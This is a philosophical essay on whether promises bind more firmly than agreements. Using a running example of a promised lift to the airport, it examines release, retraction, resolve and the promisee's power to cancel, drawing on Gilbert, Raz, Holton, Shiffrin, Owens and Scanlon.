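# Whether promises bind more firmly than agreements: release, withdrawal and AI safety commitments

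## What is being compared: promises, agreements, contracts and resolutions

People use promises, agreements, contracts and resolutions to settle in advance what they will do, which lets them and others plan around it. Most of these commitments create new duties. Nobody has to give a friend a lift on Friday, for example, until they have said they will. Philosophers have written about promising since Aristotle, who treated keeping faith in agreements as part of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), many philosophers from Aquinas onward wrote about it partly to inform the law of contract. A narrower question is how firmly each kind of commitment binds, and in particular whether a promise binds more firmly than an agreement, which depends a good deal on what "firmly" means.

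One example will serve throughout. Ben has a flight to catch on Friday, and Ann has a car. Ann might do any of the following:

- resolve to drive to the airport on Friday, and tell nobody;
- promise Ben a lift, which he accepts;
- agree with Ben that she will drive and he will pay for the parking;
- sign a contract with him on the same terms.

The drive is the same in each case, but the cases differ in whom Ann answers to if she stays at home and in who can release her from going.

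### The four commitments

A resolution is an intention formed to withstand a later temptation to change one's mind. Ann expects to want to stay in bed on Friday, so she resolves now to get up and not to reconsider then. A resolution is firmer than an ordinary decision, but even an ordinary decision gives a person some reason to act on it. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1993) describes Molly, who decides to eat lunch in the factory cafeteria. If Molly sets off for a restaurant without having changed her mind, something is amiss, because her decision gave her a reason to go to the cafeteria. Still, nobody would say that she had an obligation to eat there. Ann's resolution is like Molly's decision in that she doesn't owe it to anyone else.

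*Promise, Agreement, Contract* (Klass 2020) defines a promise to do something as the expression of an intention to acquire, by that very expression, a moral obligation to do it. If Ann mentions to Ben that she is driving to the airport on Friday, she has only told him her plans, but if she says "I promise to take you", she means to put herself under a duty by saying so. She need not use the word "promise", as long as "I promise to take you" would be a fair translation of what she said. Ben must also accept the promise, or at least not reject it. Ann is then the promisor and Ben the promisee.

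Some philosophers use "promise" more widely. Seana Shiffrin applies it to voluntary commitments to other people in general, and for Thomas Scanlon a promise is roughly the expression of a firm intention to someone who wants that assurance. The narrow definition works better for a comparison with agreements, since most agreements would already count as promises on Shiffrin's usage.

In an agreement, two or more people settle what one or each of them is to do. Klass's example is an agreement with his friend Christian to read a book and discuss it. He has not thereby promised to read it, and the evidence is that Christian could sensibly ask "Do you promise?" if he had doubts. The agreement does involve a pair of intentions that mesh, since each man has an intention about what both will do and builds the other's likely performance into his plans. Agreements are easy to make. In the case that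 Gilbert works through, Mike proposes to Jane that he walk the dog, Fido, at three and that she feed him at five, and Jane says that's fine. They now have an agreement, because each has openly expressed willingness and knows that the other has too.

Ann and Ben's agreement is also an exchange. Lewinsohn's *Paid on Both Sides* says that in the ordinary case, each party agrees to do their part in order to get the other to do theirs. Ann agrees to drive so that Ben will pay for the parking, and he agrees to pay so that she will drive. Philosophers dispute whether such an agreement is anything more than two promises, one from each party. Gilbert thinks it is, and calls it a joint commitment, a single commitment that the parties make together.

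Breaking an agreement can wrong the other party just as breaking a promise can, but the duty may have a different source. Klass suggests that it might come from the other person's reliance on the agreement, the invitation to trust that one gave by agreeing, a duty of reciprocity, or the importance of the friendship. He borrows the philosopher David Owens's distinction between obligations a person undertakes and obligations she incurs. Ann undertakes a promissory duty by declaring an intention to have it. She may only incur the duty that comes with an agreement, much as people incur duties to their friends without announcing them. Ann can therefore always avoid promising by adding "but I'm not promising". Klass doubts that she could avoid the duties of an agreement so easily, and notes that it would be odd to call someone a friend while disclaiming every obligation of friendship. This difference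 concerns how the obligations arise and leaves open how people can get out of them.

For Klass, a contract is a collection of legally enforceable obligations between private persons, who acquire them by voluntary acts and choose at least part of their content. The most common kind in English and American law requires an exchange, which lawyers call consideration, and Ben's payment for the parking meets this requirement. This kind of contract does not require a promise in the narrow sense. A customer who telephones his grocer and asks for a ten-pound bag of flour has made a contract to pay for it once the grocer sends it. But a grocer with bad memories of this customer could still sensibly ask whether he promised to pay.

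English law also requires an intention to create legal relations. American law does not, although the parties may prevent a contract from forming by making clear that they want no legal effect. An informal arrangement for one friend to give another a lift could therefore be hard to classify. A signed document drawn up as a contract leaves much less doubt under either rule.

### Duties, claims and the powers to cancel them

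Once Ann has promised Ben, she has a directed obligation, which is a duty owed to a particular person. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker 2017) gives the example of someone who promises to help Stephanie move house and then doesn't turn up. That person does wrong, and also wrongs Stephanie. If Ann stays in bed, Ben's sister, who is waiting at the other end of the flight, may be as disappointed as Ben, but Ann has not wronged her, because Ann owed her nothing.

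Seen from Ben's side, the directed obligation is a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* says that Ben has a claim that Ann drive him if and only if Ann has a duty to Ben to drive him. Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, also treats the two as equivalent. She tests whether someone has a claim by asking whether a breach would wrong that person in particular. She also thinks the notion of a claim is more problematic than most philosophers suppose. One camp holds that to have a claim is to control another person's duty, which means being able to demand performance, waive it or seek compensation. The other holds that it is to have an interest weighty enough to justify the duty. The airport example fits both views, since Ben has the control and, with a flight to catch, the interest as well.

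Ann and Ben can change these duties and claims on purpose. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls this a normative power, which is the ability to impose or cancel duties, or to confer or revoke rights, by an act intended to do so. Someone who smashes a neighbour's fence may acquire a duty to repair it, but they haven't exercised a normative power, because they didn't smash the fence in order to acquire the duty. Klass counts three normative powers in a promise, which are Ann's power to make it, Ben's power to accept or reject it, and Ben's power to release her afterwards.

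Release happens when the person who is owed a duty cancels it. If Ann has promised to drive Ben on Friday and he tells her on Wednesday, "Don't worry about Friday, I'll take the train", she no longer has to drive him. She does not break her promise by staying home, and Ben has no grounds for complaint.

Retraction is an attempt by the person under a commitment to withdraw it, as when Ann says "Actually, I take that back." Caponetto argues in *Actually, Scratch That!* that a person can retract only her own speech acts, and that some retractions succeed only if the audience recognises and accepts them. *Nevermind* (2024) treats every retraction as a proposal, which the other side can reject. On that account, when Ann tries to take back a promise to Ben, she is asking him to let her withdraw it, and his answer decides whether she does. Nobody else can reject the retraction of a private resolution,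 because it has no audience.

The parties to an agreement rescind it when they all end it together, as when Ann and Ben talk on Thursday and decide to drop their plan. (Rescission has a different, technical meaning in contract law.) Gilbert compares commitments to locks. A personal decision locks Ann into a course of action, but she holds the only key. An agreement has at least two keys, one for each party, and the lock opens only when every party turns theirs. Klass agrees that Ann cannot free herself alone, but says that each side has the power to release the other. That wording would allow Ben to excuse Ann from driving while he still owes the parking, whereas for Gilbert nobody can cancel the commitment for one party and keep it for the other.

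### Four senses of "firm"

To say that one commitment binds more firmly than another could mean at least four things.

It could be a remark about *exit*, meaning who can end the bond. Ann wakes on Friday not wanting to drive anywhere. If she has only resolved to go, she can free herself by changing her mind, but if she has promised Ben, she stays bound until he releases her.

It could instead concern *conditions*, the events that end the bond without anyone's choosing to end it. Suppose Ann was to drive and Ben was to pay for the parking space by Thursday, but Ben doesn't pay. If they had exchanged two unconditional promises, then on Gilbert's analysis Ann would still have to drive, because Ben's breaking his promise doesn't affect hers. If they had an agreement, she holds, their obligations depend on each other, so Ann's ends once Ben has broken the agreement. In Gilbert's own example, the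 question is whether Jane still has to feed Fido at five if Mike never walked him at three. The parking case is a cleaner test, since somebody ought to feed a hungry dog whatever Mike did. If Gilbert is right about the structure, the promise is the firmer bond in this sense, because it survives an event that ends the agreement.

The third sense is *weight*, the strength of the reason that the commitment gives. After Ann and Ben have made their agreement, Ben asks, "Do you promise?", and Ann says yes. The journey and the terms stay the same, but Klass observes that asking for a promise is asking for extra assurance, and that giving one makes non-performance more wrongful than it would otherwise have been. Raz explains this extra force by saying that Ann's promise gives her both a reason to drive and a reason to disregard most considerations against driving, such as wanting to stay in bed.

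Weight and conditions are easy to confuse, because either may justify Ann in staying at home. Gilbert separates them with two cases. In the first, Sally is out for a walk when she sees a child fall and break an arm, and she is obligated to help at once. A minute later an elderly person collapses nearby with a heart attack. Sally is no longer obligated to help the child immediately, so she violates no obligation by running to the elderly person. In the second, someone who has agreed to attend a party misses it to save a life. She acts rightly, but she breaks an agreement that is still in force, because a stronger reason outweighs her obligation without ending it. Klass reports a related argument from Raz that promisors can set a promise's conditions but not its weight. On this view, Ann can add "unless it snows", which limits the circumstances in which she has to drive, but she can't decide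 that her promise will count for only half as much as other people's.

The last point of comparison is *remedy*, or what follows a breach. Suppose Ann fails to appear and Ben takes a taxi for £60, saving the £15 he would have spent on parking. Under the contract, he could ask a court for the £45 difference, which would leave him as well off as if she had driven him. Klass stresses that contract remedies generally seem meant to compensate, as this one would, rather than to punish or deter breach. If Ann made only a bare promise that falls outside contract law, Ben may have no legal remedy, but that alone does not free Ann of obligation. The legal philosopher John Gardner held that a person who fails in an obligation acquires a second one, to come as close as she still can to performing the first. For Ann, that might well mean paying for the taxi. If she had merely resolved to go, she would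 owe nobody anything.

A commitment can score high on one of these measures and low on another. The signed contract provides a stronger remedy than the promise, but if the remedy is money, Ann can also estimate what it would cost her to stay in bed. Legal force does not guarantee moral weight. Klass asks, but does not settle, whether a consumer is morally obliged to follow online terms that it would have been irrational for her to read. Conversely, a promise made to a dying companion on a desert island, an old example in the literature on promising, intuitively binds even though no court will hear of it and the companion will not be alive to complain of a breach. The companion's death also leaves nobody who can release the promisor.

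### The puzzle

The difficulty about promises and agreements arises within the first sense, exit.

Ann has no say in ending her promise. She has to drive Ben unless he decides he doesn't want the lift, in which case her duty ends even if she had been looking forward to the trip. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that the promisee has a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in the matter at hand. Owens uses a very similar case, in which the promise of a lift home gives the passenger the right to require the driver to take him. The arrangement in which the bound party cannot withdraw but the other party can release her may be called asymmetric retraction. An agreement gives Ann more say, because she and Ben must both consent to rescind it. By that comparison the promise looks like the firmer bond, because the person it binds has no part in undoing it.

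But Ben can end the promise on his own with a text message, whether or not he has a good reason. He needs Ann's consent to end the agreement, so if a colleague offers him a free ride on Thursday night, he still has to keep his half of the bargain until she releases him. A bond that one person can end at will looks looser than one that takes two people to end, so by that comparison the agreement is firmer.

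Both comparisons start from the same facts about who can release whom, and both are about exit. Distinguishing exit from conditions, weight and remedy therefore does not resolve the conflict between them.

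## Resolve: why a firm decision is not yet an obligation

Ann can call off a private resolution without asking anybody, so it raises no such dispute about exit. David Hume denied that resolving could create an obligation. Thomas Hobbes had already made an argument that would explain why, although he was writing about sovereigns and their laws.

### The act of mind behind a promise

Hume makes his claim in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he asks whether people could have made promises before any society had a custom of promising. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, explains that such a natural promise would need both the words "I promise" and an accompanying act of mind. Hume argues that this act cannot be a resolution to do the promised thing, because resolving alone never imposes an obligation. It cannot be a desire to do the thing either, because people can promise what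 they would hate to do. His eliminations leave only willing the obligation itself, which he finds baffling. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compares it to transubstantiation, in which a form of words and an intention supposedly change the nature of an object. He concludes that promises make no sense until people have a convention for them.

A reader can reject that conclusion and still accept the first step. Raz, for instance, thinks people can create duties by acts intended to create them, so he isn't puzzled by the idea of willing an obligation. But he doesn't think a decision creates a duty the way a promise does.

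The airport case supports Hume. If Ann drops a resolution that Ben never heard about, he has no complaint. Telling him about it wouldn't be enough to give him one. The philosopher Alida Liberman points out in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that someone who announces a resolution to run a marathon has not promised her listeners that she will run it.

Liberman nevertheless thinks a promise expresses a resolution, which is close to the view Hume dismissed. She argues that the state of mind a sincere promise expresses can't be a desire, because someone can sincerely promise to attend Friday's faculty meeting while wanting to be elsewhere. An ordinary intention is too weak. Suppose a musician asks a friend to promise to come to tonight's show, and the friend says he promises but adds that his plans might change if he gets a better offer. He hasn't really promised, though he may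 well intend to go. Liberman concludes that only a resolution is firm enough, and she makes the resolution conditional on the promisee's acceptance.

She then argues for a duty from three premises. A promisor expresses a resolution that is conditional on acceptance. Such a resolution commits the person who has it, rationally and morally, other things being equal. And anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind takes on the commitments that go with it, whether or not she is in that state. So an insincere promisor, who never resolved to do anything, still has to do what she promised. The theory also covers promises that are hard to explain on other theories, such as one from a friend so unreliable that nobody expects him to keep it, or one to somebody who then dies.

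This weakens Hume's position less than it seems. His point is about resolve alone, and Liberman agrees that an unexpressed state of mind can't create duties between people. She also says that resolutions morally obligate people only in some cases, and her account of promising needs a case in which someone else has accepted. So resolve could be part of every sincere promise without being the source of Ben's claim.

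### Hobbes on binding oneself

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wanted to show that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, so Hobbes thought he was free of it already. The reasoning extends to anyone who tries to bind herself, and to an organisation with a policy that it can rewrite. For Ann's resolution it goes like this:

1. If the resolution binds Ann, it binds her to herself and to nobody else.
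2. Whoever can bind can also release.
3. So Ann can release herself whenever she likes.
4. Anyone who can be free whenever she likes is free already.
5. So the resolution does not bind Ann.

The second premise is false as it stands. When Ann promises Ben a lift, she binds herself but can't release herself. A better version would give the power of release to whoever holds the claim. Ben holds the claim to the lift, so the third step no longer follows and the argument doesn't affect Ann's promise. If Ann owes the drive only to herself, she holds both the claim and the duty, and the argument works as far as the third step.

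This repair fits what Hobbes says elsewhere about obligation. In the chapter that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, a man comes under an obligation by laying down a right, either by transferring it to particular people or by renouncing it, and he must then not hinder whoever benefits. Both cases involve someone else, whereas Ann lays down no right when she resolves to get up early.

The fourth premise is harder to defend. A tenant who can end his lease at any time by writing to the landlord still owes rent for each day on which he hasn't written. Having the power to cancel a duty is different from having used it. Suppose Ann explicitly promises herself that she will drive on Friday, but when Friday comes she turns off the alarm and goes back to sleep. Release is an act performed in order to cancel a duty, and going back to sleep is not obviously such an act. She might have broken her promise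 without releasing herself from it. Janis Schaab, who defends the coherence of obligations to oneself, similarly argues that the case against them assumes that nobody could violate an obligation she was able to cancel.

This gap matters little, though, because whenever Ann notices that she would rather stay in bed, she can cancel the duty first and then stay there with a clear conscience. Only people who forgot to cancel such a duty would ever breach it. So even if Hobbes was wrong that the duty doesn't exist, he was right that it gives Ann very little protection against changing her mind.

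Vows and oaths are harder cases, because people treat them as more solemn than promises, but it can be unclear who receives them. Thomas Aquinas thought a vow was a promise made to God. It required deliberation, then a purpose of the will, and finally a promise, which completed the vow. Someone at the second stage had made up his mind but had not yet vowed. Because a vow of this kind has a recipient, Hobbes's argument doesn't apply to it.

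Liberman has proposed instead that a vow is a resolution without exceptions, so no illness or change of fortune will end it. But if Ann vows never to drink again and makes the vow to nobody, she can apparently still take it back. Kyle Fruh, by contrast, thinks an oath has no counterparty. If an oath can create a duty that its maker owes to nobody, herself included, then Hobbes's first premise fails and it is no longer clear that anyone can release her. Such an oath would be harder to get out of than a promise to Ben, though it would also be hard to say whom she wrongs by breaking it.

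### How a resolution holds

Ann can drop her resolution at any time, but she still gains something by making it. The philosopher Richard Holton has given the best-known account of what she gains. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) treats giving up a resolution as a worse failing than giving up an ordinary plan. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and then decides they would prefer another is at worst fickle, but someone who gives up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat can be accused of weakness of will, which is a more serious charge.

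Holton defines weakness of will as the *unreasonable* revision of a resolution in the face of the inclinations it was supposed to defeat. Philosophers have usually identified it with acting against one's own judgment of what is best, which Holton thinks is a mistake. He imagines a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat but has never intended to do so and cheerfully admits it. The man is inconsistent, but he isn't weak-willed in the way he would be if he kept vowing to stop and kept giving in. Some revisions are reasonable. A person who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one would be stubborn to carry on.

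To explain how people hold out against temptation, Holton distinguishes between revising a resolution, reconsidering it and rehearsing it. To revise it is to change it. To reconsider it is to suspend it while deciding whether to change it, which is dangerous when temptation is near. He compares this to taking the bolts off a sluice gate to feel the force of the water. To rehearse it is only to remind oneself of the resolution, and perhaps of the reasons for it, without suspending it. People trying to stop smoking have to rehearse so that they notice when they have picked up a cigarette. Holton thinks willpower is mainly the effort of not going on to reconsider.

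Holton's evidence for this is mixed. The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues told young children that they could have one cookie as soon as they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Mischel expected that seeing the larger reward would help them wait, but the children who could see it did far worse than those who couldn't. Seeing the single cookie was just as bad. Those who succeeded covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one fell asleep. Holton infers that seeing the cookies prompted the children to reconsider, although it might simply have made them want the cookies more. He also relied on experiments in which people who had resisted chocolates gave up sooner on a later puzzle, as if their willpower had tired. He warned that those findings were too new to be secure, and large replication projects have since found little or no effect.

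### The morning cigarette

Holton uses the case of a smoker to approach a separate question, whether it is *rational* to refuse to reconsider. She is young and fit and enjoys cigarettes, but for the usual reasons she wants to give them up soon. No single cigarette will do her much harm. Whenever one is within reach, she prefers smoking it to resisting, and she can tell herself that she'll still be able to give up afterwards. If she always acts on her strongest desire of the moment, she will never stop, even if she wants to stop more than she wants any particular cigarette.

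So she picks a day to stop. Her usual cigarette early this morning would set her up nicely for work, and she has no reason to skip it if she has resolved to stop next week, but she seems to have one if she has resolved to stop today. Only the resolution differs, since her health and cravings are the same either way.

That looks suspiciously like "bootstrapping", in which a person gives herself a reason to do something merely by intending to do it. Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention Holton builds on, objects to this. If it worked, anyone could make a foolish act reasonable by deciding on it. Holton replies that the resolution gives the smoker a reason not to reopen the question when a craving prompts her to. Once she has reopened it, her resolution is just one consideration among many, and she might reasonably decide to smoke. Refusing to reconsider is like avoiding long division in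 a case Holton imagines, where a perverse god punishes everyone who does it correctly. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would make them irrational, or they could avoid long division, which would merely be a nuisance.

Temptation also affects judgment. By the time the smoker has the packet in her hand, she may be ready to believe that today is a bad day to stop. According to the abstract of "Rational Resolve" (2004) in Holton's *Bibliography*, a resolute person can rationally leave two questions closed, what she is going to do and what it would be best to do. She therefore never forms the belief that smoking would be best, although she would if she thought the matter over.

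Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009) give an example of why it can be sensible to keep to a plan without reconsidering it. A ship's commander knows that an attack is coming from somewhere within a thirty-degree arc. He could wait, calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile. But he expects further attacks, so he plans to fire a barrage across the whole arc and turn his attention elsewhere. He is right not to reconsider, even though he knows that more thought would show him a way to use fewer missiles. But if he did reconsider and concluded that he ought to change the plan, it would be irrational not to change it.

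Holton's cases give several grounds for reconsidering a resolution, though he doesn't offer a complete rule. A person may reconsider if the resolution was trivial and the contrary desire is unexpectedly and justifiably strong, if something far more important comes up, or if she realises that carrying on would be wrong. She may also reconsider if the resolution no longer serves its purpose, or if she comes to believe that it rested on a false premise, provided that the contrary desire didn't produce the new belief as a rationalisation. If Ann resolved to drive because she thought the trains were on strike, she can reconsider when she learns that they are running, but not just because the bed is warm.

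These grounds can conflict with the point of having resolved. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers a fortune to anyone who forms the intention to drink a toxin that will make them ill for a day. A brain scanner detects the intention, and the money arrives before they have to drink. The intention has then served its purpose, which is a reason to reconsider, but the wish to avoid being ill is the inclination it was meant to withstand. Holton thinks that anyone who does reconsider should pour the toxin away, but he finds it much harder to say whether they should reconsider. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, rejects a "Self-Promise Argument" that if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it is also rational to drink it.

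A resolution may also fail to hold when the person needs it. Some accounts explain resolve as an intention paired with a second attitude, such as an intention or desire to stick to the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) objects that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that any reasons for the second attitude will be insufficient too. If that is right, these accounts have not explained how resolve works, but it would not follow that a person who gives in has failed in a duty to anyone.

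### Where decisions and promises part

Raz brings decisions and promises closer together than Holton does. He thinks that a decision, like a promise, gives Ann an exclusionary reason, his term for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Once she has decided to drive, her warm bed no longer counts against driving, though a medical emergency still would. Raz lets her think about the bed as much as she likes, so long as she doesn't act on the thought, whereas Holton sees the danger in thinking about it at all.

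Bales and Handfield (2021) also give resolutions more force than Holton does. They worry that a tempted person's beliefs and desires can make giving in look rational while his resolution makes it look irrational. They propose that resolving to do something provides a reason to do it, as long as the person formed the resolution rationally. That reason can lapse, so a jogger who breaks both legs should abandon her resolution to jog. But even if they are right, a reason to act is not yet an obligation, as with Molly and her lunch in the cafeteria.

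Raz says that promises resemble decisions only "up to a point". Decisions help people carry out complicated projects of their own, such as writing a symphony, while promises let other people depend on them. This difference affects who can lift the exclusion. Ann can bring the warm bed back into consideration by reopening her decision, even if it would be weak of her to do so. If she has promised Ben, reopening the question in her own mind changes nothing, because only Ben can release her.

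Unlike a broken resolution, a broken promise can also leave a duty to explain. Liberman's 2015 thesis, which has the same title as her article, describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for drinks but instead drives an injured cyclist to hospital. He does what he ought to do, but he still owes his friend a call to explain. If he had only resolved to spend the evening at the bar, he would not owe anyone an explanation.

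### Resolve when somebody has to go first

Other people have most reason to care about a person's resolve when they must act before he does. Suppose two neighbours agree to do an unpleasant job for each other, and one of them does hers first. The second neighbour now has what he wanted, so it may well not be in his interest to do his share. If the first neighbour had foreseen this, she would not have started, and both would have been worse off. Hobbes thought that without a power to enforce such covenants, whoever performed first would betray himself to his enemy.

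Holton suggests that people can solve this problem by developing a habit of not reconsidering their resolutions to reciprocate, and by getting others to recognise it. He thinks ordinary morality already demands something similar. People expect the second neighbour to do his share without first working out whether he should. If he does work it out, he has had one thought too many, even if he reaches the right answer. In his lecture notes, Holton adds that adults teach children who have made a promise not to reopen the question of what to do, and he wonders whether this is a central moral skill.

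H. A. Prichard's essay "Exchanging" suggests that an exchange involves a promise, since a person who gives something up needs the same kind of confidence that he will receive the other thing in return. Prichard expresses this confidence in terms of resolve. In binding himself, each party thinks that if the other binds himself to do something, the other will do it. This concerns what the parties expect of each other and does not make resolve the source of their duties.

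Ben therefore has good reason to prefer a resolute promisor, who is more likely to turn up. But his claim on Ann doesn't depend on how resolute she is. If she promises him a lift while meaning to stay in bed, he can still hold her to it. If she secretly resolves to take him but promises nothing, he can't demand a lift, however certain she is to come. The promise and the resolution can also end at different times. When Ben texts on Wednesday that he'll take the train, Ann no longer owes him a lift, though she may still be resolved to drive to the airport. If he sends no text and her resolve gives out on Thursday night, she still has to take him.

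## Why only the promisee can release the promisor

Ann can't release herself from her promise, but Ben can release her without her consent. In *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, the philosopher Brendan de Kenessey gives the example of promising his partner, Dee Dee, that he will wash the dishes tonight. If she tells him to relax instead, his obligation ends. If he says he's tired and asks to leave them until tomorrow, his obligation ends only if she agrees.

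This asymmetry has two parts: Ann can't cancel her promise, and Ben can. The first could be true without the second, because if nobody could cancel a promise, Ann still couldn't cancel hers, but neither could Ben. So a theory might explain why promises bind without explaining why promisees can cancel them.

### What a release does

Forgiveness, unlike release, implies that Ann has wronged Ben, though the two are easily confused because he lets her off either way. If he releases her on Wednesday, he has nothing to forgive. If she simply fails to turn up, he can forgive her on Saturday, but she has still broken her promise. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, treats the ability to forgive as a mark of having been wronged. Ann can ask Ben for forgiveness, and he can give it, because he is the one she let down. If Ben just decides not to complain, she still owes him an apology,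 and he can change his mind and complain on Sunday. He can't take back a release in the same way, because it cancels the promise and Ann would have to make a new one.

Releasing someone from a promise also differs from pointing out that the promise never bound them. De Kenessey borrows a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson in which Bert holds a gun to Anna's head until she promises to fetch him a thousand dollars from her bank. She owes him nothing, so Bert isn't releasing her if he later tells her to forget about the money, and Anna isn't retracting her promise if she tells him it was worthless from the start.

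The German philosopher Adolf Reinach, who published a book on the foundations of civil law in 1913, distinguished between waiver and revocation. Ben can waive his claim to the lift, and the waiver takes effect when he addresses it to Ann. Ann would have to revoke her promise, which she can do only if Ben has given her the power to revoke it, for example by saying "Just let me know if you can't make it." According to *So Close and Yet So Far* (Salice and Massin, 2025), Reinach thought that Ben's claim and Ann's obligation had exactly the same content and were correlative. That explains how Ben can end Ann's obligation by giving up his claim. But Reinach also thought that promises create claims and obligations by their nature, and that looking for a deeper explanation was pointless. If he was right, there may be no deeper explanation of release either.

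Other speech acts differ in who can cancel them. If Ann asserts that the airport road is open and then learns that it isn't, she can ordinarily withdraw the assertion without Ben's permission. An officer can cancel an order to guard a gate, but the soldier who received it can't. Although the speaker can cancel an order and the hearer can cancel a promise, both follow the same rule: the person with authority over the act can cancel the duty, and the person under the duty can't. Owens groups orders and promises together as acts in which somebody creates an obligation by communicating the intention of hereby binding someone, though a promisor binds herself.

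Release is also not a kind of retraction, on Caponetto's view that people can retract only their own speech acts. Ann made the promise, so Ben can't retract it. He can only give up the right it gave him.

Someone who gives consent, unlike someone who makes a promise, can usually change her mind. If Ann lets Ben borrow her car, she may withdraw her permission later, provided that she tells him. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, draws this comparison and suggests that consent which binds someone into the future is a hybrid, perhaps a disguised promise not to revoke. Shiffrin also finds it odd that philosophers puzzle over how people can create obligations at will but seldom over how they can create permissions that way.

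### Authority over someone else's act

If Hart is right that a promise gives the promisee authority over the promisor's will, both parts of the asymmetry follow. Ben can release Ann from driving, just as he can insist that she drive, and Ann can't release herself because the decision is no longer hers. But this explanation comes very close to assuming its conclusion. Anyone who doubted that Ben could release Ann would also doubt that her promise gave him authority rather than a simple guarantee.

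Raz's definition of promising resembles Klass's, except that it includes release. *‘Trust me’*, by Ronquist, quotes the definition, which gives the addressee a right to the promisor's performance "unless the addressee releases him from this requirement". Raz defends the power to make promises as valuable because it gives people more control over their lives and lets them cooperate.

Ronquist doubts that the value of a power is enough to show that anybody has it. She imagines a society with no law or custom that allows people to sell the promises they have received. "Commodity promises", which the holder could sell, might be very useful there, but she thinks it would make no sense to say that people had the power to make them until they had in some way recognised that power and put it into practice. The same goes for release. A promise that nobody could cancel would be useful to a lender who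 knows that his friends always talk him out of collecting his debts. So the value of promising doesn't settle who should be able to cancel a promise, and Raz assumes the promisee's power of release more than he derives it.

Owens explains more by describing a more specific interest. He argues that people often want the authority to determine what someone else does, and want it for its own sake, which he calls the authority interest. Suppose Ann drives to the airport every Friday for work, and Ben is certain that she will go. He can plan around her journey, but he has no say in it until she promises him a lift. He would have less of a say if he could only insist on the lift and never decline it, so Owens can explain why Ben can release Ann as well as why she can't retract her promise. But wanting authority over other people may not be a good enough reason for having it, since many people who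 want it ought not to get it. Owens could reply that Ann gives Ben this authority freely, and only over one car journey.

An older tradition describes a promise as a transfer. Hugo Grotius compared a promise to do something with giving away property, except that the promisor gives away part of her liberty. This explains why only the promisee can release the promisor, because someone who has given a book away can't take it back but the new owner can return it. Owens questions whether anything is literally transferred. Ann used to be free to stay in bed, and Ben can now determine whether she would wrong him by doing so, but his power is not obviously the same thing as the freedom she gave up. A release also seems more like throwing a book away than returning it, because Ann can refuse to take a book back but apparently can't refuse to be released.

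### Promises between equals

Shiffrin accepts that a promise transfers the right to decide, but supports this with an argument about friendship. She imagines two friends, A and B, who are thinking of doing something important together, such as moving to the same city. A very much wants to go, but only if B does. B is inclined to go too, but has attractive alternatives and will know more later. In her example, the friends can tell each other what they intend, but they cannot make promises.

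A could then prepare for the move and risk wasting the effort, or avoid that risk by not preparing, in which case both may lose something they wanted. She could also offer B favours to make the move more appealing, which starts to look like exploitation, or keep arguing until the subject strains them both. Shiffrin describes promises as "conversation-stoppers". If B could make one, he could end the discussion even if he remained unsure that moving was the best option.

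If B could retract his promise, A would be exactly where she was when he merely told her his intentions, so the argument explains why promisors can't retract. Shiffrin also explains why A can release B. A vow B made to himself, or an elaborate announcement of his intentions, would give A no say in what he does. A promise gives her a part in the decision, because she can insist that he keep it or let him off. Shiffrin finds the same thing in children, who care a great deal about promises even when their parents are loving. A child has little official power over what happens to her, and a parent who makes her a promise shares some of that power with her.

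Not every promise reduces an imbalance of power. In one of Shiffrin's own cases, a man with a long record of unpaid debts promises to repay a lender so rich that he would have preferred to give him the money. The lender already had more power than the borrower, and the promise also gives him the sole power to release the borrower. Shiffrin claims that people need the *ability* to make promises if they are to have decent relationships, not that each promise must correct an imbalance. A general ability can be worth having even if some uses of it are lopsided, so the case is not a serious objection to her view.

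She also recognises that friends may differ over when a promisee should release a promisor. If Ann wakes up with flu and the trains are running, Ben ought to let her off. But that doesn't mean she is released if he selfishly refuses. Her illness may outweigh the promise and so justify her staying in bed, but Ben still hasn't cancelled it.

### Assurance and consent

Thomas Scanlon tries to explain promises without a special power to create obligations. He relies on a more general duty towards people whom one has deliberately led to expect something. van Roojen, in *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, gives the full text of Scanlon's Principle F, which has six conditions. Applied to Ann and Ben, they are:

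1. Ann voluntarily and intentionally leads Ben to expect that she will drive him, unless he consents to her not doing so.
2. She knows that he wants assurance of this.
3. She acts in order to give him that assurance, and has good reason to believe that she has succeeded.
4. Ben knows that she has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Ann intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. Ben knows that she has this knowledge and intention.

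If all six hold and Ann has no special justification for staying at home, she must drive Ben unless he consents to her not driving.

Scanlon's principle mentions Ben's consent twice, as a condition on what he expects and on what Ann must do. Scanlon therefore arguably writes release into the principle, but van Roojen does offer a reason for it. If Ann fails to come, it is presumably because staying at home suits her better, so she has no complaint. Ben's interests are the ones she is likely to have ignored, because he would presumably have released her if her staying at home had suited him too. Since the duty exists to protect Ben, it is reasonable that he can give up that protection.

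The promisee's expectation alone can't explain why release requires the promisee's consent. If Ben becomes convinced on Wednesday that Ann will oversleep, he hasn't thereby released her. Shiffrin has a similar case, developed from one of Scanlon's, in which Harold gets Hedda to promise to keep an embarrassing secret and then worries aloud that she is bound to gossip. Hedda still has to keep the secret. Conversely, if Ben releases Ann, her duty ends even if he still expects her to come because he knows she is stubborn. Scanlon therefore needs the consent clause as a separate part of the principle, and has to justify it by the purpose of giving assurance.

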